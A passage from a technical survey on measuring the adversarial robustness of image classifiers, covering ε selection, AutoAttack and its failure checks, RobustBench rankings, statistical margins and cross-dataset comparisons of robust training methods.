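The adversarially trained network is the best of the five at ε = 1/255 but the worst of the four robust ones at 8/255, where the network trained with a provable bound leads it by 19 points. Both limits are within the range that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10, so a paper that reported only one of them could support either ranking. The reversal shows that a ranking of trained models can depend on ε, but we can't attribute it to the training methods alone because the networks weren't all trained for the same threat model.

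Adding a second or third value of ε doesn't remove the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite sets of ε values with no overlap, there exist a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every value in the first set and the other is better at every value in the second. The construction is artificial, but it shows that results at a few values of ε can't guarantee how classifiers rank at the values in between. The researchers also checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large conferences in 2019 and 2020. Of these, 12 reported a single value of ε and only 5 covered a range thoroughly.

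Rankings can also change with the norm. One of their CIFAR-10 networks was more robust than another at an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 but less robust at an ℓ2 limit of 0.1, though both limits are typical. An evaluation therefore needs a separate robustness curve for each norm.

A tester can also use the curves to match datasets by outcome, finding the ε on each dataset at which a reference method's robust accuracy is, say, 50%. This can't show which dataset is harder to defend, because it sets their robust accuracy equal. It might show whether a second method improves on the reference by similar amounts on both. But the match would depend heavily on how the reference models were trained. The MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues fails soon after ε passes its training limit, so its 50% point reflects that limit more than any property of handwritten digits. The curves of Risse and colleagues for MNIST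 and Fashion-MNIST also change slope near 0.1, the limit for which those networks were trained.

### A procedure for choosing the range

These rules can show which values of ε make sense on each dataset separately, but none of them converts an ε on one dataset into an equally demanding ε on another. A tester can combine the rules as follows.

1. State the norm, the pixel scale, the attacked input and the size of the picture. If the model has to resist a particular attacker, start from what that attacker can change.
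2. Find images of different classes that are identical or nearly so, and inspect their labels. Report any that you remove.
3. Measure the class separation on all training and test images, in the norm of the attack. For each ε under consideration, count the images that have a neighbour of another class within 2ε. The count shows how many images are involved in an unavoidable conflict, which the smallest distance alone doesn't.
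4. Make altered pictures that are meant to change the class, some with a program and some by hand, and ask people to label them at several values of ε. Set the top of the range below the point where labels begin to change. If none of 300 pictures changes label, the true rate for pictures made in that way is probably below 1%.
5. Measure the curve from ε = 0 to the top of the range, with closely spaced values at the low end, where rankings may already reverse. Mark the customary ε on it so that readers can compare the result with earlier work.
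6. If pictures differ in size and the norm is ℓ2, give results both at the same ε and at an ε scaled with the width.
7. Fix the range before comparing models, and report every point at which two curves cross.

On dataset variants ε stays fixed and the distances change, so testers should report the separation of each copy next to its robust accuracy.

For CIFAR-10, the procedure supports a range from 0 to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. A maximum of 16/255 would still be below half the class separation, but it would need a test with people first, since changes of 25/255 can mislead them. On SVHN, half the separation is only 12/255, so 8/255 is acceptable but 16/255 is too large. For MNIST, the usual 0.3 is too large a maximum, even though it is below half the separation. Tramèr and colleagues tested people only at 0.3 and 0.4, so a lower limit such as 0.1 or 0.2 would need its own test. Results at 0.3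 are still useful for comparison with older papers, as long as readers know that a higher score there isn't always better.

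## Running and reporting attacks so that the numbers are comparable

Even with ε fixed, measured robust accuracy depends on how well the attack finds adversarial examples. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks with 21 methods and attacked them with both 50-step PGD and AutoAttack. Under PGD, networks trained with a fast method called SSAT reached 51.5% robust accuracy, compared with 46.3% for standard adversarial training. Under AutoAttack the order reversed, with SSAT at 38.3% and standard adversarial training at 44.3%. PGD therefore overstated robust accuracy by 13 points for SSAT and 2 points for standard adversarial training.

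A tester can reduce the risk of such reversals by working in this order:

1. Fix the attacked input and the pixel range. Decide whether the attacker acts before or after preprocessing, and give the attack program the valid range of pixel values, usually 0 to 1.
2. Fix the test images. Use the whole test set, or draw one random sample, save the image numbers and use the same images for every model. Keep the images that a model already gets wrong, since they count as lost.
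3. Run a standard attack on every model.
4. Look for signs that the attack failed.
5. Write an attack adapted to the model, and count an image as lost if any attack succeeds on it.
6. Report the settings, the results and their uncertainty.

### What each part of AutoAttack catches

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It combines two versions of PGD with two attacks that work differently.

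Both PGD versions use Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks whether to reduce them after 22, 41 and 57 of its 100 steps, then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if an interval at the same step size brought no improvement, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

The first version raises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. A network computes these probabilities from a score for each class. If the correct class's score is far above the others, its probability rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to 0, so the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all scores by 100 can cause this without changing any prediction.

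The second version avoids the problem with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR loss} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the score of the correct class, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest score of any wrong class, and $s_{\text{first}}$ and $s_{\text{third}}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the scores are 10, 7 and 2, and the correct class has the 10, the loss is −3/8. Scores of 1,000, 700 and 200 give the same loss. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, with a slightly different denominator, and targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

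The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary, again for nine target classes. It follows the gradients of the scores, so a flat loss doesn't necessarily stop it. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help, so it is useful against models whose gradients are misleading.

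The table shows Croce and Hein's results, in percent, for two networks by Mądry and colleagues and for three other CIFAR-10 defences, by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Pang and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020).

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
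| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The cross-entropy attack almost completely failed against Pang and colleagues' network, while the DLR attack succeeded on every image. FAB found no adversarial examples for Xiao and colleagues' network, where Square Attack worked best. In four of the five rows, the value in the last column is lower than the value for the best single attack because different attacks succeed on different images.

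The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable. It always came within 12 points of the robust accuracy found by the best single attack, whereas the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points above it. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 deterministic models, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 steps.

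### Signs that an attack has failed

Accuracy under attack must approach zero as ε grows. At ε = 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, an attack can turn every image the same grey, so accuracy on ten equally common classes can be at most 10%. If measured accuracy there is 30%, the attack is missing adversarial examples, and its result at ε = 8/255 is suspect too. Accuracy that rises at a larger ε also means the attack is failing.

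Adding steps or restarts to an attack should barely change the measured accuracy. If going from 50 steps to 100 lowers accuracy by several points, the search was too short. But a stable result doesn't prove that the attack worked. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, and it tended to level off at a lower loss than APGD reached. More steps also can't help if the gradient is zero.

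A tester should compare different kinds of attack. If a single-step attack does better than a many-step one, or a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient-based one, the gradients are probably misdirecting the search. On eight of the nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, the gradient-free Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks they compared.

It also helps to count how many gradient entries are exactly zero and to repeat the attack with all class scores divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. Dividing the scores leaves every prediction unchanged, so it can't change true robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's test of Atzmon and colleagues' network, before the scores were divided, nearly all gradient entries were zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores was enough to make PGD's estimate of robust accuracy far more accurate.

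### Equal settings, unequal attacks

Copying an attack's settings from one dataset to another doesn't make the results comparable. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, ten steps of 2/255 are enough to move a pixel from one end of the allowed range to the other. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the same ten steps can move a pixel by at most 0.078, about a quarter of ε.

AutoAttack scales its step sizes with ε, but it targets nine classes on every dataset. Those nine are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100 and 9 of 999 on ImageNet. The highest-scoring wrong classes are usually the easiest to reach, so leaving out the rest may weaken the attack only slightly, but the effect differs between datasets. For Mądry and colleagues' networks, the targeted DLR attack alone gave a robust accuracy 2.1 points higher than the full AutoAttack on MNIST and 0.2 points higher on CIFAR-10.

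The gap can also widen as the task gets harder. Pan and Yao used adversarial training with weight averaging, which averages the network's parameters over the course of training, on three datasets:

| Dataset | Classes | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Difference in points | Difference as a share of the PGD result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.7 | 7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 31.90% | 26.90% | 5.0 | 16% |
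| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 26.15% | 19.77% | 6.4 | 24% |

A tester with only the PGD results would underestimate how much robust accuracy falls from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet. A better method than fixing the number of steps is to increase the effort on each dataset until accuracy stops falling and several kinds of attack give similar results.

### Adapting the attack to the model

A standard attack can miss a weakness that is specific to one design. To adapt the attack, the tester first identifies what obstructs the standard one. If the model rounds its input, the tester can use BPDA to approximate the missing gradient. If the model combines several networks or refuses suspicious inputs, the attack's loss must account for every part that affects the final decision.

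AutoAttack has to be changed throughout for randomized models. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step and made Square Attack keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs of the model. They left out FAB because its solutions lie so close to the decision boundary that the next random draw can undo them. The modified AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of a randomized CIFAR-10 model by Wang and colleagues (2019) from the reported 51.5% to 45.6% at ε = 8/255.

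Adaptive attacks can still be too weak. Croce and colleagues point out that researchers have broken several defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks also make comparisons uneven, since experts may spend weeks attacking one model and an afternoon on another. A report should therefore give each model's accuracy under the same standard attack, along with its lowest accuracy under any attack tried so far. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that the ranking by Croce and colleagues lists both figures.

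### How to read RobustBench

The RobustBench ranking runs AutoAttack on all its models. According to its website, adaptive attacks take too much time and can't be standardised, but a standard attack is accurate enough if the ranking restricts which models may enter. A model must have gradients that are generally nonzero, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Models that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without being more robust. RobustBench makes an exception for models with provable guarantees, and invites adaptive attacks where AutoAttack's software flags a result as possibly too high.

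On ImageNet, the ranking's software resizes and crops each photograph as the model expects before running the attack, so the perturbation applies to the cropped picture. Two models may receive different crops or picture sizes at the same ε, and neither score measures robustness to an attacker who alters the original file.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gathered the 186 adversarially trained models then in the four tracks for small pixel changes:

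| Track | ε | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

As of July 2026, the top-ranked CIFAR-10 entry in the ℓ∞ norm was a large network using MeanSparse, with 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. Stalder and colleagues treated 73.71% robust accuracy as the previous best. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so the ranking may lag behind published research. MeanSparse also set an ImageNet record of 59.64% in 2024, which later entries may have surpassed.

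The CIFAR-10 record is 15.6 points higher than the ImageNet record, but this gap has no clear meaning. On ImageNet, the attacker may change each pixel value by only half as much, the model must choose among 1,000 classes instead of ten, and lower clean accuracy limits how high robust accuracy can be. The competing networks and their training data also differ. Even the two CIFAR-10 tracks, which use the same photographs, have means 23 points apart because their threat models and networks differ.

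The notes also matter when comparing scores within a track. Some older CIFAR-10 entries used ε = 0.031, or about 7.9/255. For others, the ranking uses the accuracy reported in the original paper because that paper's attack was slightly stronger than AutoAttack.

### Fixed limits, smallest changes and proofs

Let $d^\star(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify image $x$. A fixed-ε attack such as AutoAttack tries to show that $d^\star(x)$ is at most ε. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest successful change and returns its size $d(x)$. A certificate proves that every change up to some size $r(x)$ is harmless. Together they give

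$$r(x) \;\le\; d^\star(x) \;\le\; d(x)$$

For example, an image may have a robustness certificate up to 3/255 and a known adversarial example at 9/255. The model is then robust on that image at ε = 2/255 and not robust at 10/255, but its robustness at 8/255 is unknown. A fixed-ε attack at 8/255 would show that the model is not robust there if it succeeded, but would be inconclusive if it failed.

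Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined minimum-norm attacks into sets that measure a whole robustness curve. They ran a pool of attacks on 17 models and, for each image, kept the smallest successful change that any attack found. They then used a program to build each set one attack at a time, adding the attack that brought the measured curve closest to the pool's best result relative to the computing time it took. They tested the selection on 13 other models from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model.

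At the customary ε, robust accuracy in the ℓ2 norm was on average 1.5 points lower under the largest set of attacks than under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack had overstated robustness there. In the ℓ∞ norm, robust accuracy was 0.2 points higher under the set, so AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the limit where researchers use it most. The set used up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image and AutoAttack used at most about 7,600, but AutoAttack has to run again for every ε on the curve.

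Scionis and colleagues suggest a shortcut for comparing a new model with an old one. They reject the new model if a short attack already puts its curve below the old model's curve from the full attack, because more computing time can only lower a curve. This saves time, but it doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, since a stronger attack might also lower the old model's curve.

They also rank models by the area under the curve, which avoids having to choose an ε. At ε = 8/255, three CIFAR-10 networks scored 67.9%, 67.8% and 66.7%, yet the third had clearly the largest area. The area gives weight to every ε until all the models fail, which can include changes large enough to alter an image's true class. The curve itself is more informative. All the attacks in the pool rely on gradients, so the method also needs a gradient-free check.

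### Random noise is a different threat

Zhang and colleagues measure probabilistic robustness, the chance that a model is right after a random change $\delta$ of limited size $\gamma$:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\gamma) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

A model can classify an image correctly under 99.9% of random perturbations and still get it wrong in worst-case robust accuracy, because one harmful perturbation is enough. The effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses changes that all move the model's score in the same direction. For a linear model with weights of equal size on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation shifts the score $\sqrt{3 \times 3072} = 96$ times as far as typical uniform noise within the same limit.

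On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 had an average probabilistic robustness of 97.64% under uniform noise of up to 0.03, but a robust accuracy of 0% under AutoAttack. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 99.63% and 46.34% on the same two measures.

The two measures also have different denominators. Zhang and colleagues average probabilistic robustness over the images a model classifies correctly without noise, but compute robust accuracy over all test images. Multiplying probabilistic robustness by clean accuracy puts both measures on the same basis. The ordinary network then scores about 92.6% under the noise (0.9764 × 94.85%) and the adversarially trained one about 83.5% (0.9963 × 83.83%), which reverses their order. At a noise level of 0.12, the adversarially trained network is still well ahead after this adjustment, at about 80% against 45%. So the finding that adversarial training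 also protects against noise holds for larger noise, but for small noise it depends on leaving out the images the model already gets wrong.

### How many images and how many training runs

A test set is a sample of the images a model might meet. If $p$ is the measured robust accuracy on $n$ randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of sampling error is ±3.1 points for 1,000 images, ±1.4 for 5,000 and ±1.0 for 10,000. The 1.2-point difference between the first and third networks in the example from Scionis and colleagues could easily come from which 1,000 images they drew. Some of the rank changes they report between values of ε may have the same cause.

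Testing two models on the same images gives a more precise comparison, because an image that is easy or hard for both doesn't affect the difference. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, both models withstand the attack on 480, only model A on 50, only model B on 20, and neither on 450. Their robust accuracies are 53% and 50%. With separate samples, the margin of error for the difference would be ±4.4 points, so the order would be uncertain. For paired results it depends on the images where the models disagree. If $b$ and $c$ are the numbers that only A and only B withstand, the margin is

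$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 50$ and $c = 20$, this gives ±1.6 points, and A is ahead by between 1.4 and 4.6.

The same paired calculation works for variants of a dataset, since each saturated test image can be paired with its original. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no matching images, so their accuracies have to be compared as independent samples. With 10,000 test images from each dataset and accuracies near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy is ±1.4 percentage points.

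These margins apply to finished models, and comparing training methods also requires training each one several times from different random starting points. In three runs on CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao found that accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 0.15 points for adversarial training with weight averaging, but 5.33 for FGSM-RS, a fast single-step method. ELLE, another fast method, averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures, so a single run could have made ELLE look either competitive or useless.

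A small spread between runs doesn't remove the sampling error, because every run faces the same test images. A report needs both figures.

### A reporting template

Publishing the outcome for each image, as well as the totals, lets other researchers make paired comparisons and add their own attacks later.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Data | Dataset and any transformation; number of test images and how the tester chose them; any images removed |
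| Attacked input | Before or after preprocessing; picture size; pixel range; whether the attack rounds to 8-bit values |
| Threat model | Norm; every ε with its pixel scale; what the attacker knows; whether any wrong label counts as success |
| Model | Architecture; training data, including extra images; ε used in training; how the tester chose the final version of the network |
| Standard attack | Name and software version; losses, steps, restarts and number of target classes |
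| Failure checks | Accuracy at a very large ε; effect of doubling the steps; best gradient-free result; share of zero gradients |
| Adapted attack | What it changes, and the accuracy it leaves |
| Results | Clean accuracy; accuracy under each attack and under all of them together; robustness curve; certified robust accuracy, if available |
| Uncertainty | Margin of error from the test images; number of training runs, with mean and standard deviation; for two models, the number of images that only one of them withstands |
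| Files | Trained model, attack code and the outcome for every test image |

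## Comparing robust training methods across datasets

A careful attack estimates the robust accuracy of one trained model on one set of images. Researchers usually want broader conclusions, for example that one training method is better than another or that one dataset is harder to defend.

### Three claims and the evidence they need

"Method A beats method B on CIFAR-10" is a claim about a single dataset. Testing it requires several training runs of each method, equally careful tuning, and an attack that works well against both. More runs and more test images make the comparison more precise.

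More runs and images add little support to the claim that one method generally beats another, because each dataset counts as only one observation for that claim. If two methods are equally likely to win on any new dataset, there is still a 25% chance that one of them will win on all of three datasets, and about a 3% chance that one will win on all of six. These figures assume that the datasets are unrelated. Such a result is more likely when the datasets are similar, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have the same format and similar content.

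Showing that CIFAR-100 is harder to defend than CIFAR-10 takes results from many methods, since a single method may suit one of the datasets better. Pan and Yao tested 20 methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Every method had lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and lower still on Tiny ImageNet.

Lower clean accuracy explains only part of that decline. With adversarial training and weight averaging, 61% of correct predictions on CIFAR-10 stayed correct under AutoAttack, compared with 47% on CIFAR-100 and 41% on Tiny ImageNet. The order of the datasets is clear for these methods if ε was the same throughout, which the paper doesn't state. The cause is less clear, because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many training images per class, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

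### What else differs between two methods

A published robust accuracy depends on the training method, but also on the network, the training data, the computing budget, the tuning and when training stopped.

Two older papers showed how much such details matter. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines. Stopping the original PGD-based method near that peak could match the gains of nearly all the newer methods. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that papers used inconsistent basic settings. On CIFAR-10, a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points, enough to hide the benefit of a new method.

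Weight averaging has a similarly large effect in Pan and Yao's results. Adding it to standard adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny ImageNet. A paper that used averaging for its own method but not for the baseline could report a gain of several points even if the new method contributed nothing.

Extra training data cause the same problem, and their use differs between datasets. According to Bunzel, about a quarter of the models in RobustBench's ℓ∞ rankings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used additional data, but only one of the 30 ImageNet models did. Many of the additional images are synthetic, and Pan and Yao warn that using hundreds of millions of them may blur the boundary between training and test data and so inflate robust accuracy.

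Tuning on the test set can create an apparent gain too. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that all have the same true accuracy, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the 20 will look about 0.9 points better than average. A competing method run only once, with its published settings, gets no such advantage.

### How the FastAT Benchmark controls the comparison

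Fast adversarial training tries to save time, usually by taking one gradient step per training batch instead of many. Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark, published in April 2026, to compare such methods under equal conditions. They rewrote all the methods in one codebase and banned extra data. They trained each method three times with different random seeds, for 100 epochs per run, using the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and image augmentation. The network was ResNet-18 for both CIFAR datasets and PreActResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet.

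They also set aside 1,000 or 2,000 training images for validation and kept the version of each network with the highest validation accuracy under 10-step PGD. This keeps the test images out of the selection, but it favours versions on which PGD happens to fail. That is a problem for methods such as SSAT, whose accuracy is much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

Pan and Yao state that they applied weight averaging to every method, but standard adversarial training seems to be an exception, since they list it both with and without averaging. The version without averaging used 0.09 GB less memory than the one with it, while basic single-step training used the same amount as the averaged version. This is consistent with weight averaging being used for the fast methods but not for the plain baseline.

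The exception affects the main conclusion that good single-step methods can match or surpass standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods scored higher than standard adversarial training without averaging, but none beat the averaged version on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, only LIET beat it, by 0.11 points, which is within the variation between runs. LIET did save time on CIFAR-10, where it came within 0.5 points of averaged standard adversarial training in 37% of the time.

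The same learning rate or penalty strength may also work well for one method and poorly for another. Training for 100 epochs takes far longer with standard adversarial training than with a single-step method, so a comparison at equal training time could give different results from one at an equal number of epochs.

### When the order depends on the dataset

A method and a dataset interact when the advantage of one method over another changes from dataset to dataset. For methods A and B on datasets X and Y, the size of the interaction is

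$$I = (A_X - B_X) - (A_Y - B_Y)$$

where each term is a robust accuracy. If A is always 3 points ahead, $I$ is zero. The table gives accuracies under AutoAttack for five of Pan and Yao's methods, in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training with averaging | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 |
| NuAT, which penalises inconsistent outputs | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 |
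| LIET, which removes label information from the attack used in training | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 |
| GAT, which adds a guiding term to the attack and a penalty to the loss | 49.15 | 22.06 | 11.33 |
| N-FGSM, which adds strong random noise before its single step | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 |

GAT is 1.38 points ahead of N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 7.46 points behind on Tiny ImageNet, so $I$ is 8.84 points. Some interactions appear only because all the scores on one dataset are low, which leaves less room for differences. That can shrink a lead but can't reverse it. The sign also changed for Chen and colleagues' rounding step, which helped on MNIST and did harm on CIFAR-10.

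GAT's clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 57.3%, nearly 10 points higher than N-FGSM's. SSAT and a method called FGSM-PCO also combined very high clean accuracy with very low robust accuracy there. These methods' settings may balance clean and robust accuracy reasonably well on CIFAR-10 but give too little weight to robustness on a task with 200 classes. Tuning each method separately on Tiny ImageNet would test this explanation.

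### Measuring agreement between rankings

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of methods and checks whether both datasets put them in the same order. With $n$ methods, $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means opposite rankings, and unrelated rankings give values near 0.

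The five methods in the table form ten pairs. From CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet, LIET moves above averaged standard training, N-FGSM moves above GAT, and NuAT drops below LIET, GAT and N-FGSM. Five pairs are reversed and five are unchanged, so τ is 0. Between CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, only LIET and averaged standard training change places, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

These five include some of the methods that moved most. Calculated from Pan and Yao's figures for all 20 methods, agreement is better:

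| Datasets compared | Pairs in the same order | τ, all 20 methods | τ without NuAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 152 of 190 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | 130 of 190 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | 158 of 190 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

(Two methods tie on CIFAR-100, so one pair has no order there.)

The best methods rank similarly across datasets, with averaged standard training, LIET and FGSM-PGI among the top four on all three. But Pan and Yao's claim that the rankings are broadly preserved overstates the agreement across the whole list. Choosing between two random methods for Tiny ImageNet based on their CIFAR-10 results would give the wrong choice nearly a third of the time. A τ of 0.37 with 20 methods is somewhat higher than chance would usually produce, but a benchmark should meet a higher standard than beating chance.

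A single method can change τ considerably. NuAT ranks second on CIFAR-10 and last on the other two datasets. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 14 points across runs, so its drop in rank may reflect unstable training. ELLE ranks last on CIFAR-10 but seventh on Tiny ImageNet. One failed run probably lowered its CIFAR-10 average. Without that run, its score there would probably be about 47%, and τ between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet would rise from 0.37 to 0.44.

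Kendall's τ also counts a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 10. On CIFAR-10, five methods score between 49.4% and 50.0%, and their order could easily change if they were trained again. To see how much disagreement comes from chance, a researcher can retrain every method on the same dataset and calculate τ between the two sets of runs. If τ is only 0.8 there, a τ of 0.75 between two datasets is little evidence of interaction between method and dataset.

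### What robust models lose in clean accuracy

Two methods with equal robust accuracy may differ in how much clean accuracy they give up. Most papers report a robust model's clean accuracy without the figure for a comparable ordinary model, so readers can't see the loss. Bunzel's VanillaBench, published in July 2026, estimates this loss for the 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench.

The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between the robust models and three kinds of reference: the best ordinary model on a public leaderboard, an ordinary model with the same or a related architecture, and an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture.

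| Track | Best ordinary model | Same or related architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have newer architectures and more training data. Bunzel tried to exclude models trained on extra data, but the best ImageNet score stayed at 91.0%. That score belongs to CoCa, which was trained on huge external collections of images and text, so the leaderboard's label for extra data is evidently unreliable.

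Comparing related architectures introduces a different error, because the networks can differ in size. Bunzel often compares a robust WideResNet-70-16, a very large network, with an ordinary WideResNet-40-8, which is smaller. In this comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ2 track gained 0.17 points of clean accuracy, but an ordinary network of the same size might have been even more accurate. Exact architecture matches avoid this error but cover only about half of the models. They also don't completely isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the robust and ordinary networks may have had different training data and settings.

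At the same ε, CIFAR-100 models lose about twice as many percentage points of accuracy to robust training as CIFAR-10 models, but their error rate grows by a smaller factor. With the same or related architectures, the average error rate rises from about 5% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10, a factor of 2.5, and from about 16% to 33% on CIFAR-100, a factor of 2.1. Comparisons of this loss across datasets therefore need to specify whether they use points or ratios.

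### Test images that are hard to attack

The choice of test images can also distort a comparison, even within one dataset. In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue that some images resist attack on many networks, and that a test set with many of them makes a defence look better than it is.

They downloaded about a million photographs for the ImageNet classes from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Three ordinary networks agreed on the correct label for 434,337 of them. The researchers then attacked these photographs with PGD at ε = 0.01, about 2.6/255, and kept the 15,554 that all three networks still classified correctly. They propose three measures of how easy a set of images is to defend:

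- The ARD score is the share of images for which the attack doesn't change the model's prediction, the same quantity as the "predictions unchanged" in Ding and colleagues' experiments.
- The AMP score is the smallest ε at which the attack changes more than a chosen share of predictions.
- The ADF score is the share of images for which the model returns to its original prediction when a defence processes the attacked image.

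(The printed procedure for ADF leaves out the defence, which makes it identical to ARD. The one for AMP doesn't clear its list of failures before trying the next ε, so it would count some images repeatedly.)

Two of the networks in the main test, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, were also used to select the resistant images, so their near-perfect scores at ε = 0.01 follow from the selection. VGG16 is a fairer test because it was not used in the selection. At ε = 0.01, it classified about 54% of the resistant images correctly, compared with less than 1% of random ImageNet images. Three other networks not used in the selection scored between 41% and 58% on the resistant images. Resistance to attack therefore partly carries over from one ordinary network to another.

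Whether resistant images are also easier to rescue is a separate matter. Pestana and colleagues tested two defences that process the image before classification. BaRT applies a random series of changes such as blurring and compression, and ResUpNet uses a network to remove the perturbation. These are VGG16's accuracies under PGD, in percent:

| Images | ε | No defence | BaRT | ResUpNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
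| Not selected for resistance | 0.01 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 12.0 |
| Not selected for resistance | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Resistant | 0.01 | 54.3 | 55.4 | 69.2 |
| Resistant | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.9 | 59.9 |

At ε = 0.01, BaRT reaches 55.4% on the resistant images and 1.1% on the others, but it adds only 1.1 points in each group. Almost all of the 55.4% comes from images on which the attack had failed anyway. At ε = 0.04, both defences add more on the resistant images, which gives some support to the claim that these images are easier to rescue.

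However, none of the accuracies with a defence reliably measures robustness, because the attack targeted the undefended network. With ResUpNet, VGG16 was more accurate on attacked resistant images (69.2%) than on clean ones (61.1%). True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so an attack that took ResUpNet into account would lower the 69.2% figure.

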